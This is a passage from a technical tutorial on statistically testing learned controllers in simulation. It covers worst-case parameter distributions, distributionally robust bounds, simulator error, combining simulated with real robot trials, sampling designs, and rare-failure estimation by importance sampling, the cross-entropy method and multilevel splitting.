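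If the good set has a different shape, the mixture argument still lets us search for the worst distribution among only the uniform distributions on boxes centred on the nominal point, but the worst box may be smaller than the full range. Lagoa and Barmish demonstrate this on an amplifier circuit with two uncertain capacitors and a limit on the output voltage. When the capacitances are drawn uniformly from the full range, 69.1% of circuits pass, but only 48.6% pass when they are drawn uniformly from a much smaller box around the nominal values. The full-range test thus gives a pass rate 42% higher than the worst distribution in the class.

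This matters for learned controllers because nobody knows the shape of their good set in advance, and a neural network can fail in a small region close to the nominal parameters. A tester can look for such regions by also computing the pass rate on smaller boxes. With two parameters, this requires no new simulations, because the full-range draws that fall in a smaller box are uniform on it. With ten parameters, only about one draw in a thousand falls in a box half as wide, so each box needs its own test.

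A similar argument applies to expected costs. If the cost curves upward as a function of one parameter, with the others held fixed, a uniform distribution for that parameter gives the highest mean cost of any symmetric distribution on the range whose density never rises away from the midpoint. The cost in the worked example curves upward, so the uniform distribution's mean of 2.86 is the highest possible in this class. A triangular distribution over the same range gives 1.78.

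If the cost is a concave function of a parameter, the mean cost is highest when the parameter stays at its nominal value, so sampling it makes the test easier. Lagoa and Barmish found this in a network of nine resistors, where the concern was the highest possible mean gain. Sampling all nine resistances uniformly gave a mean gain of 0.155, but fixing three and sampling the other six gave 0.186.

### What independence leaves out

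Parameters often vary together. A longer pole is usually heavier, and two motors from the same batch may share a defect. Drawing length and mass independently produces long, light poles that nobody could build and too few long, heavy ones. It is better to draw the underlying causes, such as the pole's length and the density of its material, and compute the mass from them.

Dependence can also invalidate the lower bound. Suppose two errors q1 and q2 are each uniform between −1 and 1, and the controller works whenever their sum lies between −1 and 1. This good set is convex and symmetric. If the errors are independent, the controller works in 75% of cases. If q2 always equals q1, it works in only 50%, and if q2 always equals −q1, it works in 100%. Each error on its own has the same uniform distribution in all three cases, so a table of tolerances for the separate parts could not distinguish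 them.

Lagoa and Barmish describe a version of the argument that replaces independence with the assumption that all directions of error in the parameter space are equally likely and larger errors are no more likely than smaller ones. The uniform distribution over a ball is then the worst case if the good set is star-shaped, meaning that a controller that tolerates an error also tolerates every smaller error in the same direction. The assumption about directions is strong, since it rules out the heavy long pole as much as independence does.

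If the good set is not star-shaped, the guaranteed pass rate is the lowest pass rate over all smaller balls. *A Statistical Theory for the Analysis of Uncertain Systems* (2007) objects that this guaranteed rate becomes unrealistic as the number of parameters grows. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. The outermost tenth of the radius holds 65% of the volume with ten parameters and 99.5% with fifty. A thin layer of bad parameter values therefore fills almost all of the ball that ends at the layer's outer edge, and the controller gets a very low guaranteed pass rate even if it works everywhere else.

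### Three sources of initial states

The simplest source of initial states is the simulator's reset distribution, which is used to start every training run. Testing on new draws from it shows whether the controller has learned the task it trained on, and makes scores comparable between studies that use the same simulator. However, the initial states it produces may not resemble those in which real machines start.

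Tests that start from states met in normal operation show how well the controller will work when someone switches it on in service. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, generate such states for a simulated chemical reactor. An existing controller first steers the reactor towards a randomly drawn temporary target for 30 time steps. The learned controller then takes over from the state the reactor has reached, which is close to a steady state.

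However, the states a system visits in normal operation depend on its controller. *Progressive Optimal Path Sampling for Closed-Loop Optimal Control Design* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) describes how a learned controller's small errors accumulate and carry the system to states increasingly unlike those in the controller's training data, which came from optimal trajectories. Logs recorded under an old controller therefore represent the states at handover well, but not the states the new controller may later steer the system into.

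The third option is to draw uniformly from the feasible region, which contains every state from which some permitted sequence of inputs would meet the constraints. This measures how much of the region the controller can handle. The resulting failure rate is not the failure rate in service. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, because drawing a pole's angle uniformly does not make the height of its tip uniformly distributed.

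Hard initial states can be very rare under the first two distributions. Reset distributions are often narrow, as in Gymnasium's cart-pole task, and a working controller keeps the system near its target, so its logs contain few states far away. In the worked example at a = 1.445, if the actuator cannot push harder than 2.225, no controller can bring the state back from beyond ±5, because the state grows by more than the strongest push can remove. If the learned controller also saw only small states in training and never pushes harder than 1.78, it loses control beyond ±4.

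With x0 drawn from a standard normal distribution, about one rollout in 16,000 starts beyond ±4. In normal operation, with random disturbances of standard deviation 0.5, the state has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so 4 is more than six standard deviations from zero. When x0 is drawn uniformly from the feasible region between −5 and 5, the controller fails in 20% of rollouts.

Karg and colleagues show that the choice of distribution for the test states can reverse a comparison. They trained five neural networks to imitate a computationally demanding kite controller on 80,000 states drawn uniformly from the feasible region, and five more on 80,000 states from that controller's own trajectories. On new states from the feasible region, the first group had a mean squared error of 0.0048 and the second group 0.2105. On new states from the trajectories, the first group's error was 0.1642 and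 the second group's was 0.0087. These errors measure how closely the networks copied the steering commands, not how well the kite flew. Karg and colleagues chose the networks trained on trajectories because the kite normally stays near those states.

For a complicated system, the boundary of the feasible region may be unknown. Running a reference controller from the same initial states helps to separate difficult starts from impossible ones. Xie and colleagues did this in a further test with a deliberately short-sighted reference controller and two learned imitations of it. From 2,000 random starts, all three succeeded in 1,208 cases, one of the learned controllers alone succeeded in 101, and none succeeded in 691. The 101 cases prove that the reactor could be saved from some states where the reference controller failed. A better controller might also succeed in the 691 cases where all three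 failed.

### How far a wrong distribution can move the result

If no combination of parameters and initial state is more than κ times as likely in deployment as in the test, the probability of failure can grow by at most a factor of κ, because it is the density integrated over all failing combinations. For κ = 3, a failure rate of 1% in the test becomes at most 3% in deployment. If a test shows with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the deployment rate is below 3% with the same confidence. The mean of any nonnegative cost function also grows by at most a factor of κ.

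Small errors in many parameters can make κ large. If each of ten independent parameters has a density up to 1.5 times the assumed one, the joint density can be up to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times the assumed one. A 1% failure rate could then become 58%, but only if the failures all occur where each of the ten densities is 1.5 times the assumed one.

The bound also favours wide test distributions. Suppose a tester draws a parameter from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, but the true standard deviation is 1.1. A value four standard deviations from the mean is then 3.6 times as likely in deployment as in the test, a value six away is 21 times as likely, and the ratio keeps rising without limit. If the two distributions are swapped, so that the test distribution is the wider one, the ratio never exceeds 1.1. Karg and colleagues stress that their guarantees hold only for the assumed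 distributions. They also ran their kite controller with draws from three other distributions, two of which extend beyond the original limits.

A second bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the utility always lies within a known range, switching from one distribution to the other changes its mean by at most the width of that range times the total variation distance. The earlier cart-pole controller scores 20 instead of 500 on some carts. If the share of those carts doubles from 5% to 10%, the total variation distance is 0.05, so the mean can change by at most 480 × 0.05 = 24 points. It falls by exactly that amount, from 476 to 452.

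Neither bound is useful when deployment puts substantial weight on values that the test excluded. In that case κ is infinite. The total variation bound still holds if the tester knows limits on the utility that apply everywhere, but it has to allow for the worst possible utility in every excluded case. If 30% of deployed carts are of an untested type, the mean score might fall by 30% of the full range.

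Without such limits, even a small share of machines outside the test range can greatly increase the mean cost. If 2% of deployed machines in the worked example have a = 1.895, just above the test range, and the rest follow the test distribution, the mean cost rises from 2.86 to 4.81. Reweighting the original rollouts could not reveal this increase, because none of them simulated such a machine.

### The worst mean over nearby distributions

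Distributionally robust evaluation turns these bounds into a test result. The tester specifies a set of distributions close to the assumed one, called an ambiguity set, and reports the lowest mean utility over the set. The result ranges from the ordinary mean, if the set contains only the assumed distribution, to the worst case, if it contains every distribution on the allowed values.

If the set contains every distribution whose density is at most κ times the test density, the worst one multiplies the density of the worst 1/κ of cases by κ and gives the rest zero probability. The worst mean is therefore the CVaR at level 1/κ. For example, the CVaR at 5% is the mean under the worst distribution whose density is at most 20 times the test density.

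With a limit on total variation, the worst distribution moves probability from the lowest-cost outcomes to the highest-cost one. For a finite list of outcomes and a small enough limit, *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the worst mean cost as the ordinary mean plus the limit times the difference between the highest and lowest cost.

The Wasserstein distance is instead the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. According to *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Shortest Path Problem* (2019), which studies uncertain travel times, one can find the worst-case mean by moving the recorded samples to worse values while keeping the average move within the limit.

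In the worked example, with a confined to 1.0 to 1.89, the three kinds of set give these worst mean costs.

| Distributions allowed | Worst mean cost |
|---|---|
| Uniform test distribution only | 2.86 |
| Density at most 2 times the test density | 4.57 |
| Density at most 3 times the test density | 6.04 |
| Total variation distance at most 0.05 | 5.32 |
| Average shift in a of at most 0.01 | 8.86 |

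An average shift of 0.01, on a range of width 0.89, can triple the mean cost. The worst distribution uses the whole allowance on machines near the top of the range, because moving one of them to 1.89 takes only a small shift and adds a lot to the mean. Without the upper limit on a, the same allowance could move some machines to the stability boundary and make the mean infinite.

The sets also differ in what the tester must do or know. For a limit on density, the tester can reweight existing rollouts. For a limit on total variation, the tester must also know the worst possible cost. For a Wasserstein limit, the tester needs the cost at parameter values that may not have been simulated, so they must either run new simulations or know how fast the cost can change between neighbouring values.

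The size of the set can be chosen from data, for example by applying the DKW inequality to measured values of a parameter. With 100 measured machines and 95% confidence, the observed and true cumulative distributions differ by at most 0.136. If the measured values of a are spread evenly over the range, the worst distribution within this limit has the 13.6% of machines with the lowest a moved to a = 1.89, and the mean cost is 9.5. With 10,000 measured machines, the limit falls to 0.014 and the worst mean cost to 3.5.

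Such a calculation covers only sampling error. If next year's machines come from a different factory, no number of measurements on this year's machines will bound the difference. The tester can instead use past changes as a guide, such as the largest distance between the distributions of two successive production years. The tester can also calculate how large the set can become before the verdict changes. If the specification in the worked example requires a mean cost below 5, the controller passes up to κ ≈ 2.3. An engineer can then judge whether any group of machines is likely to be more than 2.3 times as common as the test assumed.

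### Wrong values and wrong equations

All of these methods assume that the simulator would behave like the real machine if it had the right parameter values. But a simulator may have the wrong equations, in which case no values are right. For example, Gymnasium's frictionless cart will never slow down by itself, whatever its mass.

Suppose that the real machine in the worked example reacts to each measurement one step late. Its state then follows

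x(t+1) = a·x(t) − 0.9·x(t−1)

with x(−1) = 0. The machine is still stable for every a in the range, but it now swings back and forth around zero, which never happens in the original simulator. The cost averaged over initial states becomes 19/(3.61 − a²). At the midpoint of the range it rises from 1.42 to 12.5, and the mean over the range rises from 2.86 to 26.8. That is more than the original CVaR at 5%, which was 19.3. Even an ambiguity set that allows 20 times the test density would therefore have missed the problem.

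System identification can hide such an error. If someone fits the equation without the delay to recordings of the delayed machine, they will still get a best-fitting value of a, and with enough data the posterior will be narrow. The posterior describes only the uncertainty that remains if the equations are right. Testers can look for structural errors by comparing whole recorded trajectories with those of the fitted model. In this case, the swings that the model doesn't explain would be obvious.

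Simulators usually have both kinds of error. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gap between simulated and real robot arms to wrong parameter values, such as friction coefficients, and to inaccurate contact models and differences in lighting and surface texture that alter the camera images.

### Correcting simulations with real trials

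A few real trials can correct the average error of a simulator without any explanation of its cause. Badithela and colleagues do this in a method called SureSim, using prediction-powered inference, a statistical technique that combines many cheap predictions with a few reliable measurements. The tester simulates the policy in a large number of situations and also runs it on the real robot in a random subset of them. The estimate of the real mean is

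(mean of all simulated scores) + (mean of real score minus simulated score over the pairs)

If the simulated scores average 0.80 and the real robot scores on average 0.12 lower than in the paired simulations, the estimate is 0.68. This estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is poor, as long as the pairs and the additional simulations come from the same distribution of situations. SureSim computes a confidence interval for it using the betting method of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

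A poor simulator makes the interval wider. With many simulations, the remaining uncertainty comes from the spread of the differences between real and simulated scores. If the real and simulated scores vary equally, this spread is smaller than that of the real scores alone only when the correlation between them is above 0.5. Below 0.5, the real scores alone give a narrower interval.

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a robot arm that had to pick up and place objects. The first was a diffusion policy, a network that generates motions by gradually removing noise. It had learned from 200 demonstrations with one object, a tomato. The second was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they fine-tuned on seven objects. They collected about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. The additional simulations used objects from an existing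 library. They ran each test with 60 pairs at a 90% confidence level and repeated it on 100 random selections of the data. The savings are relative to a test that uses only real trials and gives an equally narrow interval.

| Policy and starting positions | Correlation of real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy, average over five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
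| π0, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three positions | −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, each of the 60 pairs consists of the mean of five real rollouts and the mean of 100 simulated ones, so a single test used 300 real rollouts. With 700 additional simulations, the average interval width fell from 0.187 to 0.16.

The last two rows of the table differ only in one starting position, which was hard both in reality and in simulation. Without it, the real robot's success varied less, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. A simulator's usefulness therefore also depends on the policy and the range of situations. Adding simulations has limited value too. Badithela and colleagues reused their objects to reach 50,000 additional simulations for π0, but SureSim's interval had stopped shrinking noticeably by 5,000.

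Luo and colleagues use a related technique, control variates, for self-driving cars and a four-legged robot. They multiply the simulated scores by a factor β, chosen to minimize the variance of the estimate. With n pairs, k additional simulations and a correlation of ρ, the best β multiplies the variance of the real-only estimate by

1 − ρ²·k/(k + n)

This is never above 1, so a useless simulator does no harm in theory. With unlimited simulations, halving the number of real trials requires a correlation of about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.9 would reduce the number by 81%.

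To raise the correlation, Luo and colleagues train a model that predicts the real score from the simulated score and features of the scenario. Pairs used for training cannot be used in the estimate. If half the pairs go to training and simulations are unlimited, the variance formula implies that the model must raise a correlation of 0.6 above 0.82 to improve the estimate. Training on pairs from other, similar tests leaves all the current test's pairs for the estimate.

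In practice the tester has to estimate β and the variance from the same few pairs, and the resulting interval may be too narrow. Badithela and colleagues checked this by treating one simulator as reality, so that they could estimate the true mean from 400 held-out trials. Their results suggest that the control-variate intervals can contain the true mean less often as the number of simulations grows. SureSim's guarantee is also only approximate in the robot experiments, because the library objects in the additional simulations came from a different collection than the real objects. No sufficiently large collection of real objects with matching models existed, so they removed library objects with no real counterpart in category or shape.

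Paired trials correct the simulator only for the situations the tester draws them from. If the robot later works in a kitchen with different objects, the correction may no longer apply. Paired trials also give little information about rare failures. If the real failure rate is 1%, 60 independent real trials have a 55% chance of containing no failures, in which case they can't correct a simulator that never reproduces the failure. Luo and colleagues therefore leave extreme outcomes and known failure modes to separate tests.

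## How should the samples be drawn and divided?

A tester with time for 1,000 rollouts could simulate 1,000 machines once each, or 10 machines from 100 initial states each. Both plans give an unbiased estimate of the expected utility, but in the worked example the second plan's standard error is five times as large.

### Parameter draws and repeats

Suppose the tester draws N values of the parameters and simulates M initial states for each. The average score of one such machine differs from V for two reasons. Its parameters may be better or worse than usual, which contributes a variance B, and its M initial states may be easy or hard, which contributes W/M, where W is the average variance among rollouts of the same machine. The N machine averages are independent, so the variance of their mean is

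(B + W/M)/N = B/N + W/(N·M)

If the total N·M is fixed, the second term is fixed too, and the first is smallest when N is as large as possible. The best plan is therefore to draw new parameters for every rollout (M = 1).

In the worked example, B is 21.1, the variance of 1/(1 − c²) over the range of a. W is 58.6, which is twice the mean square of the same expression because x0² has a variance of 2.

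| Parameter draws × initial states | Standard error of the mean cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 0.28 |
| 100 × 10 | 0.52 |
| 10 × 100 | 1.47 |

The last plan is only as precise as 37 rollouts that each use a new machine.

Repeats can pay off when changing the parameters is expensive, for example because someone has to bolt weights onto a real robot. If a change takes as long as r rollouts, the most precise plan for a given total time has

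M = √(r·W/B)

In the worked example, r = 20 gives M ≈ 7. The tester can then test 100 machines in the time of 2,700 rollouts, with a standard error of 0.54. Using each machine only once would allow 129 machines in the same time but raise the standard error to 0.79.

Repeats are also necessary for measuring the spread across machines, because a single bad rollout could come from a bad machine or a hard start. The variance of the N machine averages overestimates B by W/M on average. In the worked example, where B is 21.1, it would average 27.0 with ten repeats. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, derive the split between machines and repeats that minimizes the total error of this estimate. As the budget R grows, N should grow as R^(2/3) and M as R^(1/3). For 1,000 rollouts of the worked example, their formula gives about 134 machines with 7 repeats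 each. The formula requires rough values of B and W, and in their experiments a pilot run with a tenth of the budget was enough to supply them.

Removing the bias is usually better. In 2011, Sun and colleagues proposed estimating W from the differences between repeats and subtracting W/M. Zhang and Chen note that M can then stay small however large the budget is. Two repeats are enough. But variances are hard to estimate when a few machines have very high costs. In the worked example, estimating the mean cost with a standard error of 10% takes about 1,000 rollouts, while estimating B with the same relative precision takes about 87,000 with two repeats per machine.

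Repeats can be unnecessary when cost varies smoothly with the parameters. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) recounts that the 2/3 and 1/3 powers are the right split if nothing is known about the relationship, but that about one rollout per parameter value is enough if the relationship is smooth enough. The tester fits a curve through the noisy costs, so rollouts at nearby parameter values take the place of repeats at the same value. The smoothness assumption does not hold if a neural network suddenly fails at some parameter value.

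### Placing the points

Independent random draws leave gaps and clusters. Several other plans spread the points more evenly.

A grid divides each parameter's range into equal steps and tests every combination. Latin hypercube sampling divides each range into N slices of equal probability, draws one value from every slice, and combines the parameters' values at random. N rollouts then cover the whole range of every parameter, however many parameters there are. Quasi-Monte Carlo uses a fixed sequence of points, such as a Sobol' sequence, that fills the space evenly. Quadrature chooses points and weights that integrate polynomials exactly.

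The worked example shows how much the tester can gain with one parameter. The errors below are for estimates of the mean cost, which is 2.86, when the tester computes the average over x0 exactly and only has to sample a. They are standard errors for the random plans and fixed errors for the other two.

| Plan | 10 values of a | 100 values of a |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 1.45 | 0.46 |
| Latin hypercube (one draw per slice) | 0.93 | 0.07 |
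| Grid (midpoints of the slices) | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian quadrature | 0.04 | below 0.0001 |

These advantages shrink as parameters are added. With d parameters and a smooth cost, halving the error of a midpoint grid takes 2^(d/2) times as many points, which is 1.4 times as many for one parameter, 4 times for four and 32 times for ten. With independent draws, it takes 4 times as many for any number of parameters.

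Latin hypercube sampling removes nearly all the variance that comes from each uncertain quantity separately, but none of the variance from their interaction. If the tester draws both a and x0 in the worked example, the variance of 79.8 per rollout consists of 21.1 from a alone, 16.4 from x0 alone, and 42.3 from their interaction, because a large initial state raises the cost far more when a is unfavorable. A Latin hypercube of 1,000 rollouts therefore lowers the standard error from 0.28 to about 0.21.

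| Plan | Number of uncertain quantities | Smoothness | Error estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | any | not needed | standard error and confidence bounds from one sample |
| Grid | up to about three | helpful | compare with a finer grid |
| Latin hypercube | any, if they act mostly separately | not needed | repeat the whole design |
| Quasi-Monte Carlo | moderate, or many if a few dominate | helpful | repeat with random shifts |
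| Quadrature | few | essential | built in, but not guaranteed |

The points of a Latin hypercube are not independent, so Hoeffding and Bernstein confidence bounds do not apply to them, and the usual formula σ/√N typically overstates the error. A tester can instead run ten separate hypercubes of 100 rollouts each and compute the standard error from the ten averages. The same method works for quasi-Monte Carlo if each repeat shifts all the points by one random amount, wrapping any that leave the range around to the other side. Combining either plan with repeats per machine needs care, because Zhang and Chen show that Latin hypercube sampling can spoil bias corrections for the spread, including the one by Sun and colleagues, unless M grows with the budget.

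In *Designing neural network control policies under parametric uncertainty*, Turan and Jäschke use adaptive quadrature to compute the expected cost of small neural controllers during training. They treat each parameter as an extra state that never changes, so one integral covers both parameters and initial states. The algorithm splits the space into boxes, keeps subdividing where the integral is least certain, and stops when its error estimate falls below a chosen tolerance. The user therefore specifies the precision instead of the number of rollouts. Their largest problem, a chemical reactor, has two uncertain parameters and four uncertain initial values. They note that the computation needed for quadrature grows exponentially with the number of uncertain quantities, and recommend adaptive quasi-Monte Carlo for high-dimensional problems.

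The error estimate uses the same rollouts as the integral, so both miss a narrow region of failures between the points. Independent draws can also miss such a region, but the tester can calculate how likely that is.

### Comparing two controllers

When the goal is to choose the better of two controllers, the tester should simulate both with the same parameters, initial states and disturbances. This technique is called common random numbers. If the costs have standard deviations σ_A and σ_B and a correlation of ρ, the difference in one pair of rollouts has variance

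σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρ·σ_A·σ_B

With equal variances this is 2σ²·(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.9 cuts it tenfold compared with separate draws.

Suppose another controller for the worked example uses u = −0.91x instead of u = −0.9x. Its expected cost is 2.48, an improvement of 0.38. If the tester runs 1,000 rollouts of each controller with separate draws, the standard error of the difference is 0.35, so a measured improvement of that size could easily be due to chance. If both controllers are run on the same draws, their costs have a correlation of 0.98 and the standard error is 0.10.

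The random numbers must stay matched throughout the test. If both controllers read from one long stream and one of them drops the pole early, it uses fewer numbers, and the two controllers get different numbers in all later rollouts. Giving every rollout its own seed prevents this. The correlation can also be low for physical reasons. For example, two walking robots that place a foot slightly differently may soon be in unrelated situations, and common random numbers then help little. If one controller does well exactly where the other does badly, the correlation is negative and separate draws are better.

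Stopping data collection once the winner seems clear is a mistake with an ordinary significance test, because it raises the chance of a false positive. When two controllers are equally good, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of giving a significant result, but if the tester repeats it at ten evenly spaced points during data collection and stops at the first significant result, the chance is about 19%.

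Sequential tests allow for this repeated checking. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes one for real robots, where every trial takes someone's time. The evaluator chooses the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each new result, the evaluator applies a decision rule and either declares a difference, stops without declaring one, or runs more trials. The rule must not exceed the permitted error rate. Within that limit, it should detect real differences as often as possible and use few trials on average.

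The betting method described earlier for confidence intervals gives a simple rule of this kind. The tester runs both controllers in matched situations and ignores every pair in which both succeed or both fail. On each remaining pair, the gambler bets half of their money that the new controller succeeded. The money grows by half after a win and falls by half after a loss. The tester declares the new controller better once the money reaches 20 times the initial stake. If the new controller is no better than the old one, the chance of this is again at most 5%. If the new controller wins 80% of the remaining pairs, the gambler reaches the target after about 17 such pairs on average.

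### Testing a training method

All the standard errors so far apply to one finished controller. They don't cover a claim that a training method produces good controllers, because training is also random. It starts from random network weights and learns from random rollouts, so running the same program again gives a different controller.

The variance formula applies again, with training runs in place of machines. If expected utility varies between training runs with variance T, an estimate from K trained controllers has a variance of at least T/K, however many rollouts each controller gets. Rollouts of a single controller provide no information about T.

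Suppose that five runs of a training algorithm for the worked example produce gains of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, rather than 0.90 every time. The expected costs of these controllers are 2.86, 2.26, 1.99, 1.82 and 1.69. Even if the tester knows these costs exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the method's mean cost is 2.1 ± 0.6. If a rival method also had five runs and a similar spread, its mean cost would have to differ by about 0.7 for the difference to be significant in a t-test.

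Someone who only wants to deploy a controller can ignore this spread and pick the best of the five. But the top score in a noisy comparison is probably due partly to luck, so the chosen controller needs retesting on fresh draws.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

If a controller fails with a small probability p, the relative standard error of the estimated failure rate after N independent rollouts is

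√((1 − p)/(N·p))

or roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the figures for a controller of the four-legged robot Go2 that fails in 0.036% of rollouts. It takes about 2,800 rollouts to see one failure on average and 280,000 to see 100, which corresponds to a relative error of 10%. For a relative error of 1% at a failure rate of 0.1%, *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (2019) calculates that ten million rollouts are necessary.

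Importance sampling reduces this number by drawing difficult cases more often than they really occur and then correcting for it. The tester draws cases x from a proposal distribution q instead of the true distribution, whose density we call f, and computes

p̂ = (1/N) · (sum of f(x)/q(x) over the rollouts that fail)

A case that is 100 times as likely under the proposal distribution q as under the real distribution f gets a weight of 1/100. The estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce every failure that f can.

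In the earlier example of the limited actuator, the controller fails only if a standard normal x0 lies beyond ±4, which has a probability of 6.33 × 10⁻⁵. If the proposal is an equal mixture of two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on 4 and −4, about half of all rollouts fail. A failing start at exactly 4 is about 1,500 times as likely under the proposal as under the true distribution, so it is given a weight of about 1/1,500. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimated failure probability has a relative standard error of 6.7%. Independent draws from the true distribution would need 3.5 million rollouts for the same precision.

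If the tester has noticed only the failures on the positive side and uses a single normal distribution centred on 4, the 1,000 rollouts give an estimate of about 3.17 × 10⁻⁵, half the true value, again with an apparent relative error of 6.7%. The estimate is still unbiased in theory. A rollout starting at −4 would have a weight of 26 billion and raise the average sharply, but the chance of drawing a start at or below −4 is less than one in a thousand trillion per rollout.

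Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. As failures become rarer, the number of rollouts needed for a correct answer grows exponentially, but a moderate number already produces a stable, wrong answer. The usual diagnostics look fine because all the sampled failures come from the one region that the proposal covers.

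A common precaution is to take a share of the draws, say 10%, from the true distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, so the tester can apply Hoeffding's inequality to the weighted scores. However, 1,000 rollouts would still have only a 0.3% chance of including a failure on the negative side, and Hoeffding's inequality would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.39, which is valid but useless for a probability near 0.00006. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator for sets of initial states that has its own finite-sample guarantees.

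Importance weights also become unstable when there are many random inputs. Shifting the means of 500 independent standard normal inputs by only 0.1 each gives weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 12. A proposal for a long sequence of disturbances therefore has to stay close to the true distribution or change only a few of the inputs.

### The cross-entropy method

The ideal proposal is the true distribution restricted to the failures. Every failure would then have the weight p, and a single rollout would give the exact answer, but one can't construct this distribution without already knowing p. The cross-entropy method approximates it step by step. The tester

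1. chooses a family of distributions with adjustable settings and starts from the true distribution;
2. simulates a batch of draws and ranks the rollouts by a safety score;
3. selects the worst few percent, or all the failures if there are more of them;
4. adjusts the settings to fit these rollouts, weighting each by f/q;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the batches contain plenty of failures, and then draws a new sample for the final estimate.

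In the worked example, we can fit normal distributions centred on zero, with an adjustable standard deviation, to the worst 10% of each batch. The first batch has a standard deviation of 1, and its worst tenth lies beyond ±1.64. Fitting to these draws gives a standard deviation of about 2.1. The worst tenth of the second batch lies beyond ±3.4, and fitting to it raises the standard deviation to 3.7. In the third batch, 28% of starts already lie beyond ±4, and fitting to these gives a final standard deviation of 4.2. With this proposal, 1,000 rollouts estimate the failure probability with a relative error of 13%. This is less precise than the hand-made mixture, but the method found failures on both sides without needing their locations in advance.

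The choice of proposal family matters a great deal. If only the mean were adjustable, the bad starts on the two sides would cancel out and leave the proposal near zero. Or, if a small batch had more bad starts on one side, the proposal would shift that way and later batches would hardly ever sample the other side. Arief and colleagues warn that an inflexible family or a poor fit can lead to the undetected underestimates described in their theorem.

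O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, applied the method to learned driving policies. The simulated car shares about 2 km of a California highway with five others, driven by neural networks trained on recordings of human traffic. The cars' initial positions, headings and speeds are random, as are 404 weights in the other cars' networks. The safety score is the shortest time to collision during the rollout. The first policy tested had learned by imitation and used mainly lidar, a laser distance sensor. To check the method, O'Kelly and colleagues also ran 1.3 million plain simulations. The table gives the estimated number of dangerous events per million rollouts, with standard errors, for four definitions of "dangerous".

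| Time to collision at most | 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1.3 million rollouts | 12 ± 3 | 81 ± 8 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Plain, 100,000 rollouts | 20 ± 14 | 100 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 rollouts | 20 ± 9 | 66 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The method helps most with the rarest events. At 0.19 seconds, its standard error is only slightly smaller than that of plain sampling, and its estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the large baseline. This could be due to chance, or the proposal may have undersampled some kinds of dangerous event. The comparison also excludes the rollouts used to find the proposal, which came to 100 batches of 5,000 each, five times as many as in the final estimate.

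For a second policy that drives from camera images, 20 batches of 1,000 rollouts were enough to find a proposal that produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The learned proposals placed the other cars to box in the car under test and made the cars behind it 20% faster.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting avoids weights altogether. It writes the small probability as a product of larger ones, each of which is easy to estimate:

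P(failure) = P(level 1) · P(level 2 | level 1) · … · P(failure | last level)

The tester simulates a first batch of rollouts from the true distribution and sets level 1 at the score that separates the worst 10%. It keeps these rollouts and copies them until the batch is full again. It then makes a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that would take the copy back above the level. These changes follow the rules of Markov chain Monte Carlo, a way of sampling from a distribution by a random walk, so that the batch resembles fresh draws from the true distribution given that the level has been reached. The worst 10% of this batch set level 2, and the process repeats until the level reaches failure.

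In the worked example, where x0 is the only random quantity, the first four levels lie at about ±1.64, ±2.58, ±3.29 and ±3.89. Of the starts beyond ±3.89, 63% are beyond ±4, so the failure probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.63 = 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. If the random walks worked perfectly and used one new rollout per draw, five batches of 1,000 would give a relative error of about 19%. A plain test with 5,000 rollouts would have a 73% chance of containing no failures.

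Splitting requires a score that measures how close a successful rollout came to failing, so a record of only success or failure isn't enough. But it doesn't require a family of proposal distributions, and *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes it as better suited than the cross-entropy method to high-dimensional problems.

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, used splitting to test OpenPilot, Comma AI's commercial driver-assistance system, which combines neural networks for vision with a conventional planner. They again simulated highway traffic with six cars, this time for up to ten seconds per rollout, and counted a time to collision below 0.1 seconds as a failure. Failures occurred about once in 10,000 rollouts, or once in 1,250 simulated miles. For events this rare,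 splitting had up to ten times less variance than plain sampling with the same number of rollouts. Plain sampling was better for events more common than about one in a thousand.

They then trained a generative neural network on the failures that splitting had found and used it as a proposal for importance sampling. This reduced the variance by a factor of about 100 compared with plain sampling, which this time they gave extra rollouts to make up for the computation used in the search. The simulator did not model the radar that most cars with OpenPilot carry, so the real system might have avoided some of the crashes.

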